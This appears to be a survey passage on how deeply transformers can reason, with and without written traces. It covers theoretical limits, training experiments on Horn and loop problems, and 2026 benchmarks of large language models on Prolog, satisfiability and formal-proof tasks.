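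A few extra layers add more reasoning power than the same number of written tokens. Repeating a block of layers about ten times lets a transformer follow single-premise chains in an input of 1,000 tokens, while a transformer that writes a ten-token trace stays within TC0. The repeated layers update every token's vector, whereas each written token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary. As far as anyone knows, a long trace is still more powerful than logarithmically many layers, but it is slow because the model has to write it one token at a time.

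Other ways of using more computation don't replace a long trace. Blank tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel but don't add sequential steps, so with a fixed number of layers it stays in TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that blank tokens and repeated layers together can solve every problem in NC, which probably still excludes Horn problems in general. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied majority voting on the task of deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a third. They proved, under a standard assumption, that a vote over a very large number of short traces of fixed length does barely better than chance on the hardest cases, which one long trace can solve.

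These results also help test whether a model's reasoning trace contributes to its answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If a model scores above the ceiling, the content of its trace must be doing some of the computation, however the model was trained. The researchers tested this on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, a task on which the ceiling for long inputs is no better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote out the running result solved every length from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the trace was erased. Erasing the trace might hurt a model only because it had learned to rely on one, but networks trained without a trace also failed once the inputs were too long for their number of layers.

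The sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that traces are genuine derivations. The theorems of He and colleagues require only that later passes can use the text, not that it means what a reader would take it to mean.

### Worst cases and ordinary problems

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't predict what a particular model will get wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when they are small. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that it could reason to depth 10, and the same construction with 80 layers would reach depths in the seventies. A shortage of layers therefore can't explain why the models that Vompa and Tammet tested fell to chance from depth 2 onwards when they answered directly.

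The theorem about Horn rules also concerns the worst case. A network with a fixed number of layers must fail on some inputs, but these could be so rare that it still scores close to 100 per cent on a typical test. He and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks that are hard only in the worst case from tasks on which every shallow method fails for a substantial share of inputs. P-completeness doesn't show that the Horn problems in a given dataset are of the second kind. For the simpler task of following chains, however, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves, again under a standard assumption, that for any fixed number of layers there is a mix of problems on which direct answers fail at least a certain share of the time.

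For most practical tasks, nobody knows how deeply a network's architecture allows it to reason. When He and colleagues erased the reasoning traces of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Those models clearly needed their traces, but another model with the same architecture might do better without a trace than they did.

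The positive theorems show only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that whether a network learns these weights depends on its training examples.

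## Whether training finds a procedure that works on longer proofs

A transformer with enough layers, or enough room for a trace, has some setting of its weights that carries out a long deduction. Training may not find that setting, because it doesn't search through them all. It starts from random weights, or from a model already trained on text, and makes many small changes that raise the score on the examples. Researchers have trained networks on shallow problems and tested them on deeper ones, and their results seem to conflict.

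### Chains that are hard to learn from answers alone

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied the simplest kind of multi-step deduction, in which every rule has a single condition. In a preliminary test, they drew 24 random links between 24 points and asked a transformer whether one point led to another. It scored over 80 per cent after about 2,000 rounds of training, but further tests suggested it was using a shortcut. A point with many links is more likely to lead to any other point, so counting links often gives the right answer.

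They then designed a task without this shortcut. The input is either two separate loops with n links each or one loop with 2n links, and the network has to determine whether a path connects two given points. In the single loop, the two points lie opposite each other, n links apart. The table shows the case n = 3, written as rules.

| Version | Rules | Does A lead to D? |
|---|---|---|
| Two loops | A gives B, B gives C, C gives A; D gives E, E gives F, F gives D | No |
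| One loop | A gives B, B gives C, C gives D, D gives E, E gives F, F gives A | Yes |

The letters change places from problem to problem, so memorising individual rules doesn't help. Counting letters doesn't help either, because both versions use every letter once as a condition and once as a conclusion. Looking at two rules at a time also doesn't help, because in each version six of the 15 pairs of rules share a letter, and A and D appear in the same positions equally often. Three rules can be enough to tell the versions apart, because if they form a closed loop, such as "A gives B", "B gives C" and "C gives A", there must be two loops.

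Abbe and colleagues use this idea to measure how hard a task is to learn. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that carry usable information about the answer, given a count of how often each token occurs. Information is usable if, as the input gets longer, it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In the loop task, the degree is at least n, so it grows with the length of the chain. With random links, the degree is low because the links of a single point already carry usable information.

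They conjecture that a transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that training fails on a variant of the task with either one long loop or three short ones. The proof covers networks of any polynomial size, including ones with enough layers to solve the task, so the obstacle is training rather than architecture. In their experiments on the original task, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with n. A network with 10 million parameters did not learn the task at n = 7 in 100,000 rounds of 512 new problems each.

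The likely reason is that training improves a network gradually and so depends on partial progress raising the score. In the example with six letters, a network that has learned to join two rules scores no higher than one that has learned nothing, so training does not favor the change that joined them.

Abbe and colleagues find that a written trace does not remove the barrier if the network may write anything and training checks only the final answer. If the training examples include suitable intermediate steps, each step depends on only a few tokens and the task becomes learnable. Even then, some forms of trace work only at the lengths the network trained on. An "inductive" trace, in which the network builds each state of the computation from the previous one, worked on longer problems. With it, networks trained on 10-digit additions could add 18-digit numbers, and with a different input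 format they went from 4 digits to 26.

### Horn problems with matched pairs

Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers with traces and tested whether the networks could then work without traces. The training problems were Horn problems of depth 0 to 6 with at most 30 letters, generated by the rule-priority method. The tests included label-priority problems, on which the BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained had failed.

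To discourage shortcuts, the researchers added near-copies of the training problems with the opposite answer. When a query was provable, their program removed facts or rules one at a time until the query no longer followed, usually replacing them with something similar. For example, it might replace "D and A gives E" with "F and A gives E", which has the same conclusion but depends on F, a condition that can't be proved. When a query was unprovable, the program added a rule that completed a proof and deleted another rule with the same conclusion.

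This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02, but it didn't remove every clue. The number of rules whose conclusion is the query still had a correlation of 0.13 with the answer, down from 0.49, and the network might have found more complicated features that nobody measured.

Each training example contained a problem, its correct answer and a forward-chaining trace. The network was trained to produce both the answer and the trace from the problem, but the researchers blocked attention between the two so that it couldn't copy the answer from the trace. Both tasks used the same weights, so if some layers learned to recognise which rule applies next in order to write the trace, the network could also use them to answer directly.

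This joint training was essential. With 32 layers, direct accuracy on label-priority problems up to depth 6 was 99.6 per cent with joint training and 61.6 per cent without it. Adding layers didn't help networks trained only on answers. The matched pairs lowered those networks' direct accuracy on rule-priority problems by an average of 27.5 percentage points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that depends on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from when the shortcuts disappear. The globality barrier offers a similar explanation, although a mixture of depths from 0 to 6 is easier to learn from than loops that are all the same length.

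### From 8 layers to 128

As the networks with joint training got larger, they improved steadily at the depths they were trained on. The table gives their accuracy on label-priority problems with up to 30 letters.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | With trace, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | With trace, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
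| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

Vompa and Tammet counted the gap between direct answering and answering with a trace as closed at a given network size if, for that network and all larger ones, direct answering came within one percentage point of the traces at every proof depth. At the trained depths, this took 48 layers on label-priority problems and 16 on rule-priority ones. At greater depths, the gap closed in only one of six comparisons, on rule-priority problems with up to 60 letters. The 128-layer network scored 88.9 per cent directly on these problems and 81.0 per cent with a trace. With a trace, it had scored 99.4 per cent on problems with up to 30 letters, so direct answering scored higher on the longer problems mainly because trace accuracy fell.

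Traces were therefore still the better way to handle deeper proofs, but the direct results at depths 7 to 12 are also impressive. The shortcuts that Zhang and colleagues identified do not easily explain a score of 93.2 per cent on deeper proofs and on problems from another generator. More layers did not always help, however. A 96-layer network scored 77.8 per cent on the same problems, less than the 64-layer one, so luck in training may account for some of the differences. Every token also carried a label for its role, such as "fact", "condition" or "conclusion", which gave the networks some help in reading the problems.

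Forward chaining to depth 6 should take about six layers, so it is puzzling that the networks needed 48. Vompa and Tammet measured how many layers an 8-layer network took before the correct answer could be read from its vectors. When every rule had one condition, the number was close to the logarithm of the proof depth, as it would be if the network joined rules in pairs. With three conditions per rule, it was about the number of steps in the proof, which fits forward chaining. The theory of parallel computation predicts this difference. Vompa and Tammet suspect that the larger networks learn some mixture of the two methods, but can't fully explain why this takes so many layers.

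### One layer used again and again

Forward chaining repeats a single operation, so a network that repeats a single layer might learn it more easily than one with different weights at each layer. Vompa and Tammet compared a network with eight separate layers to one that applied the same layer eight times. On label-priority problems at the depths used in training, the repeated layer scored 95.9 per cent and the separate layers scored 89.1 per cent. The gain appeared only when the layers included a feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector on its own.

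Both networks scored 63.4 per cent at depths 7 to 12, but the network with the repeated layer did slightly worse on larger problems of those depths. Reusing a layer therefore helped the network learn the problems it trained on but did not help it solve deeper ones.

The comparison is not a full test of networks that repeat a layer, because both versions stopped after eight passes and forward chaining needs 9 to 12 rounds for most of the deeper problems. The main attraction of a repeated layer is that one can run it more times on a harder problem, and the comparison doesn't show whether the learned operation would keep working beyond eight passes.

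### Lean statements in four families

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) found problems on which traces were a serious disadvantage, whereas in the results discussed so far they seemed to help whenever proofs got deeper. The researchers built PITA, a collection of over 23 million propositional logic statements written in Lean, where the task is to decide whether a statement is true in every case. They trained some openly available language models to answer directly and others to write out a proof search first. The models were trained on the half of each family of statements with the shorter searches and tested on the half with the longer ones.

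Each family is described by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different proof states in a search, where a state consists of what the program may assume and what it still has to prove. The count includes states on dead ends, so depth measures how much searching there is. Proof depth in a Horn problem, by contrast, counts only the steps that must follow one another. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Renaming letters doesn't create a new statement, so "p implies q" and "q implies p" count as one statement, but "p implies p" is a different one.

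| Family | Shape | Direct | With trace | Traces with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix of "and", "or" and "implies" | Broad and shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| "Implies" only | Broad and shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Does p imply a long "or" statement? | Very narrow | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow and very deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

These scores are for Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole problems and 32 billion for the rest. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern. Tong and colleagues report that traces trailed by up to 50 percentage points, but a gap that large occurred only on the pigeonhole problems. On the long "or" statements, traces were just a few points behind.

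The raw scores exaggerate the advantage of writing a trace in the "implies" family, where 99 per cent of the training statements were true but only 14 per cent of the test statements were. The direct models mostly kept answering "true". The models that wrote traces were somewhat less prone to this, which is a real benefit but not the same as better deduction. When true and false statements count equally, the advantage of traces drops from 42 points to between 7 and 11.

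The pigeonhole result holds up better. The direct model recognised all the true statements and 81 per cent of the false ones. Counting both kinds equally, it scored 90.5 per cent, while the model with traces scored at most 59.4 per cent. A program that always answered "false" would have had a higher overall accuracy than the direct model, but only because 87 per cent of the test statements were false.

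### Why breadth favours traces and length works against them

To look for a mechanism, Tong and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer on a much simpler task. The symbols form separate chains of equal length, and the network has to determine whether one symbol leads to another. They trained it on pairs that are close together in their chain and tested it on pairs that are further apart. The number of chains represents breadth, and their length represents depth.

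The direct version did worse as the number of chains grew. Most of its mistakes were "no" answers for distant pairs in the same chain. With more chains, the training data contains more kinds of pairs from different chains, which seems to push the network towards answering "no" for any pair it hasn't seen. According to the researchers' analysis, accuracy falls with the square of the number of chains, so doubling the number of chains would cut accuracy to about a quarter.

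In the other version, the network lists all the symbols in a chain before it answers. The list is the same for distant and close pairs, and accuracy on distant pairs stayed high however many chains there were. The network generalised much worse when it stopped the list as soon as it found the symbol it was looking for.

Longer lists made the final answer harder to find. The answer depends on noticing that one symbol occurs twice, and because this small network ended up giving all the symbols equal attention, the repetition mattered less as the list grew. Doubling the size of the network's vectors let it handle chains twice as long when answering directly, but only about 1.4 times as long when using traces. Tong and colleagues don't claim that the large language models fail for this reason, but the small task shows that the same reversal can happen for reasons unrelated to proof search in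 Lean.

### Traces that never finish and answers without a proof

On the pigeonhole problems, about half the traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving an answer, and Tong and colleagues counted these as wrong. One trace agreed with the correct search for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59, after which it followed a different path and never finished. Among the traces that did finish, roughly 72 per cent had the right answer. This is still below the direct model's score, so failure to finish explains most of the gap but not all of it.

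Answering directly may also have been easier on this family of statements than it sounds. Tong and colleagues made its 51,000 statements from only 36 sets of conditions, by grouping the parts with brackets in every possible way. Regrouping changes the length of the search but not whether the statement is true. The same conditions could therefore appear in training with a short search and in the test with a long one, and a network might answer correctly just by recognising the conditions.

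The long "or" statements have an even simpler solution. Each states that p implies a list of letters joined by "or", which holds exactly when p is in the list. Attention can check that in very few steps, while a Lean trace may need thousands of tokens to take the list apart. On both families, a direct model can find a much shorter method than the search it would otherwise have to copy.

Tong and colleagues also used Lean to check a 7-billion-parameter model's traces on 100 longer problems from each family. The model often gave a right answer without a correct trace. In the "implies" family, it got 59 answers right, but only 23 of them had a trace in which every step was acceptable and the conclusion was properly reached. When the model declared a statement true, its trace should have contained a proof. It did in all 32 cases for the long "or" statements and 19 of 29 for the unrestricted family,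 but in only 1 of 37 for the "implies" family and none of the 15 pigeonhole cases.

On the pigeonhole problems, Lean accepted on average the first 82 per cent of the steps in a trace. A single bad step invalidates a proof, but the model can still choose the right one of two possible answers after a bad step. This supports the sceptics' doubts about whether an answer depends on the trace before it. It also shows the value of a checker, since all 52 proofs that Lean accepted were, as expected, of true statements.

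### Learning to write traces from rewards

The networks in these experiments copied traces that a program had written. Reasoning models usually learn instead from rewards for correct final answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies when such rewards are enough for a transformer to learn a step-by-step procedure.

Each problem in the study contains two separate chains of letters and a starting letter. The model has to name the last letter of the chain that contains the starting letter. It writes one letter after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward only if that is the right end. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on chains of 12 letters, using only problems that started at most four steps from the end. It then solved every test problem, including those that needed 11 steps, by writing out the letters of the chain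 in order.

This is a clear example of generalizing to more steps than in training, though the task was easy in some respects. The letters were shuffled into new chains for each problem, but training and test problems always had two chains of 12 letters, so only the trace became longer. Each step also required just one link, and no rule required several conditions to be met first.

The researchers proved that this kind of training works if the problems include enough easy ones. Before training, the model is only slightly more likely to step forward than back, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it starts two steps from the end, it will often get there before it jumps, so stepping forward a little more often earns noticeably more reward. If it starts 200 steps away, it will almost certainly jump at some point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. A small improvement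 then hardly changes the reward.

If a fixed share of the problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the number of training steps needed grows only as a power of the chain's length. If every problem requires working through at least a fixed fraction of the chain, the model stays almost unchanged even after exponentially long training. The proof of the first result also assumes that the remaining problems are all hard, with none of intermediate difficulty, but experiments suggest that this isn't necessary.

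A similar experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, used systems of arithmetic equations. The researchers tested the model on problems of difficulty 15, a number that reflects how much reasoning the answer takes.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did much better on the hardest problems after training on easier ones than after training on the hardest problems alone. But training on only very simple problems didn't prepare it for the hard ones either.

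Training with rewards doesn't always help much. When Vompa and Tammet used a standard reinforcement learning method to further train their best networks, which had already learned from correct traces, the networks' generalisation hardly changed. Training on the traces may already have produced most of the improvement that rewards could.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that for tasks such as keeping track of cups while somebody swaps them, a transformer that learns from traces can solve longer problems than those it trained on. How much longer depends on the structure of the task. The transformer's attention has to keep finding the relevant token as the text grows. If the range is too short, recursive self-training can extend it. The network solves problems somewhat longer than those it trained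 on, trains on its own solutions, and repeats. For ordinary models, this would work only while most of the solutions are correct, because otherwise the network would learn from its own mistakes.

### Differences in task, training and test

Abbe and colleagues find that training fails on the loop task when nobody tells the network what to write in its trace, but the reinforcement learning study finds that training can succeed without such guidance. The two studies differ in their training examples and starting points. In the loop study, all the loops in a training set are equally long, and the network starts from random weights. The reinforcement learning study assumes that some training problems are easy and that the model already tends to step forward. Without the easy problems, training becomes impractically slow there too.

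| Study | What the network learned from | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues, loops | Answers to equally hard problems | New loops of the same length |
| Vompa and Tammet | Answers and short traces, depth 0 to 6 | Depth 7 to 12, and another generator |
| Tong and colleagues | Either answers or long proof searches | Longer searches |
| *Outcome-Based RL* | Rewards, on problems of at most 4 steps | Up to 11 steps |

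Although their results on traces seem to conflict, both studies of logic problems suggest that written steps help a network reach deeper conclusions as long as it can keep the growing text in order. In Vompa and Tammet's experiment, a trace lists new conclusions, so it never needs more than one entry per letter. In PITA, the network has to copy out whole proof states, explore dead ends and then return to the right place. When Vompa and Tammet doubled the maximum number of letters to 60, their traces also became less reliable. The 8-layer network's accuracy with a trace fell from 87.1 to 60.8 per cent on label-priority problems at depths 7 to 12.

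The studies also differ on whether learning from traces improves direct answers. Tong and colleagues briefly trained models that could already write proofs to answer directly. On the unrestricted family, these models had a median score of 69 per cent, against 82 per cent for models that continued with traces. Vompa and Tammet trained both skills together from the beginning, on about 1.4 million examples in each pass through the data, and direct answering needed dozens of layers to catch up. Brief extra training on an existing model is a much weaker test than joint training of whether a model can learn to do the steps internally.

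None of these experiments on chains or logic problems tested networks far beyond their training range. Vompa and Tammet doubled the depth, and the reinforcement learning study nearly tripled the number of steps. The best result was a perfect score at 11 steps on a task with single links. On the Horn problems, the networks still made some errors at depth 12. Forward chaining would solve both kinds of problem at any depth. Commercial reasoning models learn from far more varied problems than these small networks did, so they may work at much greater depths, but only tests on deeper problems can establish how deep.

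## How deep current models can reason, and whether their derivations hold

Researchers tested small networks on Horn problems with a depth of at most 12. In 2026, three groups tested large language models on harder logic problems. The models worked on their own, without a solver or proof assistant to correct them.

### A proof with thousands of steps

Al-Negheimish and colleagues published their Prolog problems in October 2026. They designed them so that a model never has to choose between rules. One of their illustrations is a company policy with four rules:

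- An employee may use a system if they have approval for it and have completed security training.
- An employee has approval for a system if the system is on the authorised list and the employee has passed verification.
- An employee has passed verification if they have passed a background check.
- An employee has passed a background check if somebody has confirmed their identity.

Suppose that payroll is on the authorised list, and that Alice has completed her training and confirmed her identity. Then it follows, at depth 4, that Alice may use payroll. In the test, the names are meaningless, and a rule may change the order of the objects, as in "p(X, Y) if q(Y, X) and s(X)", so the model has to keep track of which object belongs in which position.

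Each program also contains a second set of facts about other objects, with one object changed so that the query about them can't be proved. In the policy example, the program might also include facts about Bob, but with Carol's identity check in place of his. Each program therefore gives one provable query and one unprovable query, so 100 programs at every even depth from 0 to 22 give 2,400 queries.

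The table gives the median size of the programs.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

The proofs branch, so they take more work than the simple chains Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe. Rules have a little over two conditions on average, and every condition needs its own proof. Depth measures only the longest path through a proof. A complete derivation at depth 22 uses every rule in the program, so it applies about 2,400 rules and looks up about 3,200 facts. (The other facts belong to the second query.)

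Eight reasoning models, all released between February and April 2026, answered each query once. They had no tools, so they couldn't run a Prolog interpreter. They could write up to 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for three Qwen models, and even the longest programs fit easily in their context windows.

All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) did best, staying highly accurate up to depth 16 and scoring 67 per cent at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 (also April 2026) was about as accurate until depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. The Prolog interpreter that confirmed the correct answers took about half a second on the largest programs.

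The researchers acknowledge that a higher token limit might have raised the scores. This is plausible for the Qwen3.5 models, which often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10, but less so for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. The programs contain about seven tokens per line, so writing down each of the roughly 5,600 goals in a depth-22 proof once would take about 40,000 tokens. The limit allowed for that, but these three models wrote far less, so they must have skipped much of the derivation or tried to do it without writing it down.

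### Drifting towards "unprovable"

Beyond depth 10, as the programs grew, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whatever the query, and GPT-5.5 did the same to a lesser extent. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Only 48 per cent of those 188 answers were right, so an "unprovable" answer from the model was no evidence that a query was unprovable.

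GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable queries at that depth. To check whether its reasoning was right, the researchers compared its explanations with the fact they had altered.

| Reason GPT-5.5 gave | Cases |
|---|---|
| The altered fact | 34 |
| Something else, which was in fact provable | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| No reason, only the answer | 14 |

At least a quarter of these correct answers therefore came with a wrong reason. The 29 cases in the last two rows are harder to judge, because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the model may have identified the altered fact in the full trace. A language model sorted the explanations, and its sorting was only partly checked by hand.

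A guess would almost never pick out one altered fact among thousands, so in its 34 successes GPT-5.5 must sometimes have traced the right path through a very large program. When it wrongly rejected a provable query, it typically began the derivation correctly, then reported that a fact was missing when it was in the program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the altered fact in only 11 per cent of its correct rejections.

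Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that current models have not learned a robust form of backward chaining. That conclusion is fair for models of spring 2026 working alone, since a robust procedure wouldn't report a fact as missing when it is present. But the best of these models had learned more than a shortcut, because counting rules or facts can't distinguish between two queries about the same program.

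### Long programs and deep proofs

Deeper problems in this test are also longer, so the decline could come from having to find facts in a long text. A first statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the decline to length, but this kind of analysis can't reliably separate the effects of two factors that increase almost together.

The researchers therefore generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within each one, so that a query at depth 2 came with as much text as a query at depth 10. They tested four open-weight models on this version: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

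| Depth | Original programs | Length of original | Programs of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 tokens | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 tokens | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 tokens | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 tokens | 68.3% |

At depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact in the program, the longer text lowered its score by about 14 percentage points. Going from depth 0 to depth 10 in texts of the same length lowered it by another 17, so length and depth matter to a similar extent.

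This comparison still doesn't separate depth from proof size, because a deeper conclusion also rests on more rules in total. A fairer test of depth alone would compare a long chain of steps with a shallower, branching proof that has the same number of steps. The comparison also stops at depth 10, so it can't explain why GPT-5.5 declines at depth 20, where the programs are almost 20 times as long.

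### When a high score means nothing

When premises can use "or" and negation freely, a model may have to guess a letter's truth value, follow the consequences and undo the guess. Zhang, Chen and Chen tested this in July 2026 with satisfiability problems and found that the usual scoring method made many models look far better than they were.

The first test used random formulas of 75 letters with three letters per clause, 320 of them at each of several densities (clauses per letter). Most of the models were right almost every time at a density of 3.5, where nearly every formula has a solution, and most were wrong almost every time at 5 or more, where hardly any formula does. A program that printed "satisfiable" without reading the formula would produce the same pattern, scoring 95 per cent at a density where 304 of the 320 formulas have a solution.

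To remove this advantage, the researchers built pairs. They took a formula with no solution and made one small change that gave it one, such as negating a letter, swapping it for another or deleting a clause. For example, these four clauses have no solution:

1. not A, or B
2. not B, or C
3. not B, or not C
4. A

Clause 4 requires A to be true, but the other three clauses rule that out. If clause 4 becomes "not A", the formula has a solution with A and B both false. The two versions have the same number of clauses and nearly the same text.

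Zhang, Chen and Chen define the accurate differentiation rate as the share of pairs for which a model is right about both formulas.

| Way of answering | Ordinary accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0% |
| Tossing a coin for each formula | 50% | 25% |
| Right on every satisfiable formula and 60% of the others | 80% | 60% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% |

The paired score can't exceed the lower of the model's accuracies on the two kinds of formula, so a bias toward one answer can't raise it. The score requires a program that labels the formulas reliably, and a solver can easily do this here.

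### Following chains and searching

On pairs with three letters per clause (3-SAT), the strongest model in the study, GPT-5 from August 2025, scored 79 per cent at 25 letters and 35 per cent at 50. The 35 per cent figure is rough because only about a fifth of the runs at 50 letters finished within the time limit. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 20 per cent with 25 or more letters, while their ordinary accuracy was around 50 per cent.

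The prompt may have put those models at a disadvantage. It called for a step-by-step method but limited the output to the verdict, two statistics about the search and any solution found. Models without a reasoning trace may well have answered directly as a result, whereas reasoning models could work the problem out in their trace first.

The researchers also built pairs with two letters per clause (2-SAT), which need no guessing. The clause "not A, or B" amounts to two single-condition rules, "A gives B" and "not B gives not A". A formula has no solution exactly when some letter leads to its own negation and the negation leads back to the letter, which can be checked by following chains of these rules.

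GPT-5 stayed highly consistent on these pairs up to 50 letters, the largest size tested. DeepSeek's reasoning model did well on small formulas but faltered at 25 letters, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, failed on almost every pair beyond 10. GPT-5 could evidently read a 50-letter formula and keep its parts in order, so its trouble with 3-SAT most likely comes from the search itself. Length may also contribute. Random formulas stop having solutions at about one clause per letter in 2-SAT and 4.26 in 3-SAT, so the hard 3-SAT formulas are probably much longer.

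The form of a problem mattered too. Zhang, Chen and Chen translated the 3-SAT pairs into equivalent vertex cover problems, where the task is to decide whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. GPT-5's paired score at 25 letters fell from 79 to about 27 per cent. The usual translation creates several points for each clause, so the larger problem size could account for much of the drop.

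Across all the models, 75.3 per cent of individual answers stayed the same after the translation, which the researchers take as a sign of stable decision rules. Some of that stability is surely just bias, because a model that gives the same answer to every question would also show no change.

Logic grid puzzles, such as working out from clues who lives in which house, also combine chains with search. The best-known recent collection is ZebraLogic, which Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues published in 2025. Al-Negheimish and colleagues report that accuracy on it fell sharply once a puzzle had more than 10 million possible arrangements. A puzzle with four houses and five attributes has just under 8 million arrangements (24⁵), because each attribute can be ordered in 24 ways. One with five houses and four attributes has 207 million.

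The number of arrangements is only a rough guide to how much reasoning a puzzle takes, since one good clue may rule out most of them. Some cells of the grid follow from the clues one step at a time. Others require reasoning by cases, such as supposing that the cat lives in the second house, deriving a contradiction, and concluding that it doesn't. *Certify What You Plant* (2026), which measures the minimum number of steps needed to solve a problem, leaves out some ZebraLogic cells because its logics have no rule for reasoning by cases. Models also fail on the Prolog problems, which require no search, so a large number of arrangements is not the only source of failure.

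### Proofs that a program can check

Requiring a complete proof keeps a model from being right by luck, as it can be on a yes-or-no question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 models on ProofGrid, a collection of 15 tasks that involve writing proofs, checking them or filling gaps in them. Most of the proofs use a small formal language that the prompt explains in a few pages, and a program checks every step.

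The researchers ran many of the proofs through two checkers. The strict checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules of the language exactly. The lenient one repairs small slips, such as a missing bracket or taking the left half of "A and B" where the proof needs the right half, but it still rejects any step that doesn't follow. Scores were often much higher with the lenient checker. On short proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60 per cent with the strict checker and 94 per cent with the lenient one. In one example, its English plan for the proof was correct, but its formal version went wrong because it grouped three statements joined by "and" incorrectly.

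The table gives scores for three of the strongest models: Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The scores are lenient ones for tasks that have them.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short proofs, usually with about 3 letters | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Proofs that a circuit has a fault, about 18 letters | 94% | 87% | 14% |
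| Proofs from eight families of hard problems | 72% | 53% | 44% |
| Proofs from three axioms and one rule | 71% | 39% | 14% |
| Longer proofs of the same kind | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Filling a gap in a chain of equations | 82% | 61% | 41% |

The short proofs are easy partly because three letters have only eight combinations of true and false. In the circuit problems, the premises describe what each gate does when it works normally and give an output that is wrong for the inputs. The model has to prove that at least one gate is faulty. Under the strict checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped to 44 per cent on these problems and GPT-5.2's to 12 per cent. Sceptics could fairly say that a proof with errors is not a proof, but the models were writing in a language they had never seen, without the error messages that a programmer or Lean user would get at once.

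Among the eight families, the strongest models did best on Horn-like problems, in which one letter implies the next, and worst on problems that contain an implicit counting argument. In one such family, each premise constrains only a few letters, but together the premises imply both that at least k letters are true and that fewer than k are. No small group of premises is contradictory on its own. No model solved 40 per cent of these problems, although they are smaller than many of the easy ones. Pigeonhole problems are hard for resolution-based solvers for much the same reason.

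Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes got around this difficulty by recognising what a problem described. In more than a dozen of the 70 graph-colouring problems, it worked out from the bare formulas that they described a map-colouring puzzle. In one, it found four regions that all touch one another, so three colours weren't enough, and then wrote out the formal proof. Since the proof was valid, this sensible use of knowledge is hard to call a shortcut.

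The proofs from axioms may use only three axioms and one rule, which derives q from "p implies q" and p, so even obvious statements need long and unintuitive derivations. To prove that A implies "not not A", Gemini 3.1 Pro needed nine lines and GPT-5.2 needed 25, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed. All three models were nearly perfect on the short proofs, and many of the axiom problems come from the easier end of the same source. The permitted steps therefore strongly affect what a model can prove.

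### Steps that a model rejects when asked

Many of the faulty steps in these proofs were elementary errors. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10 and "A4 implies A10", which reverses the implication.

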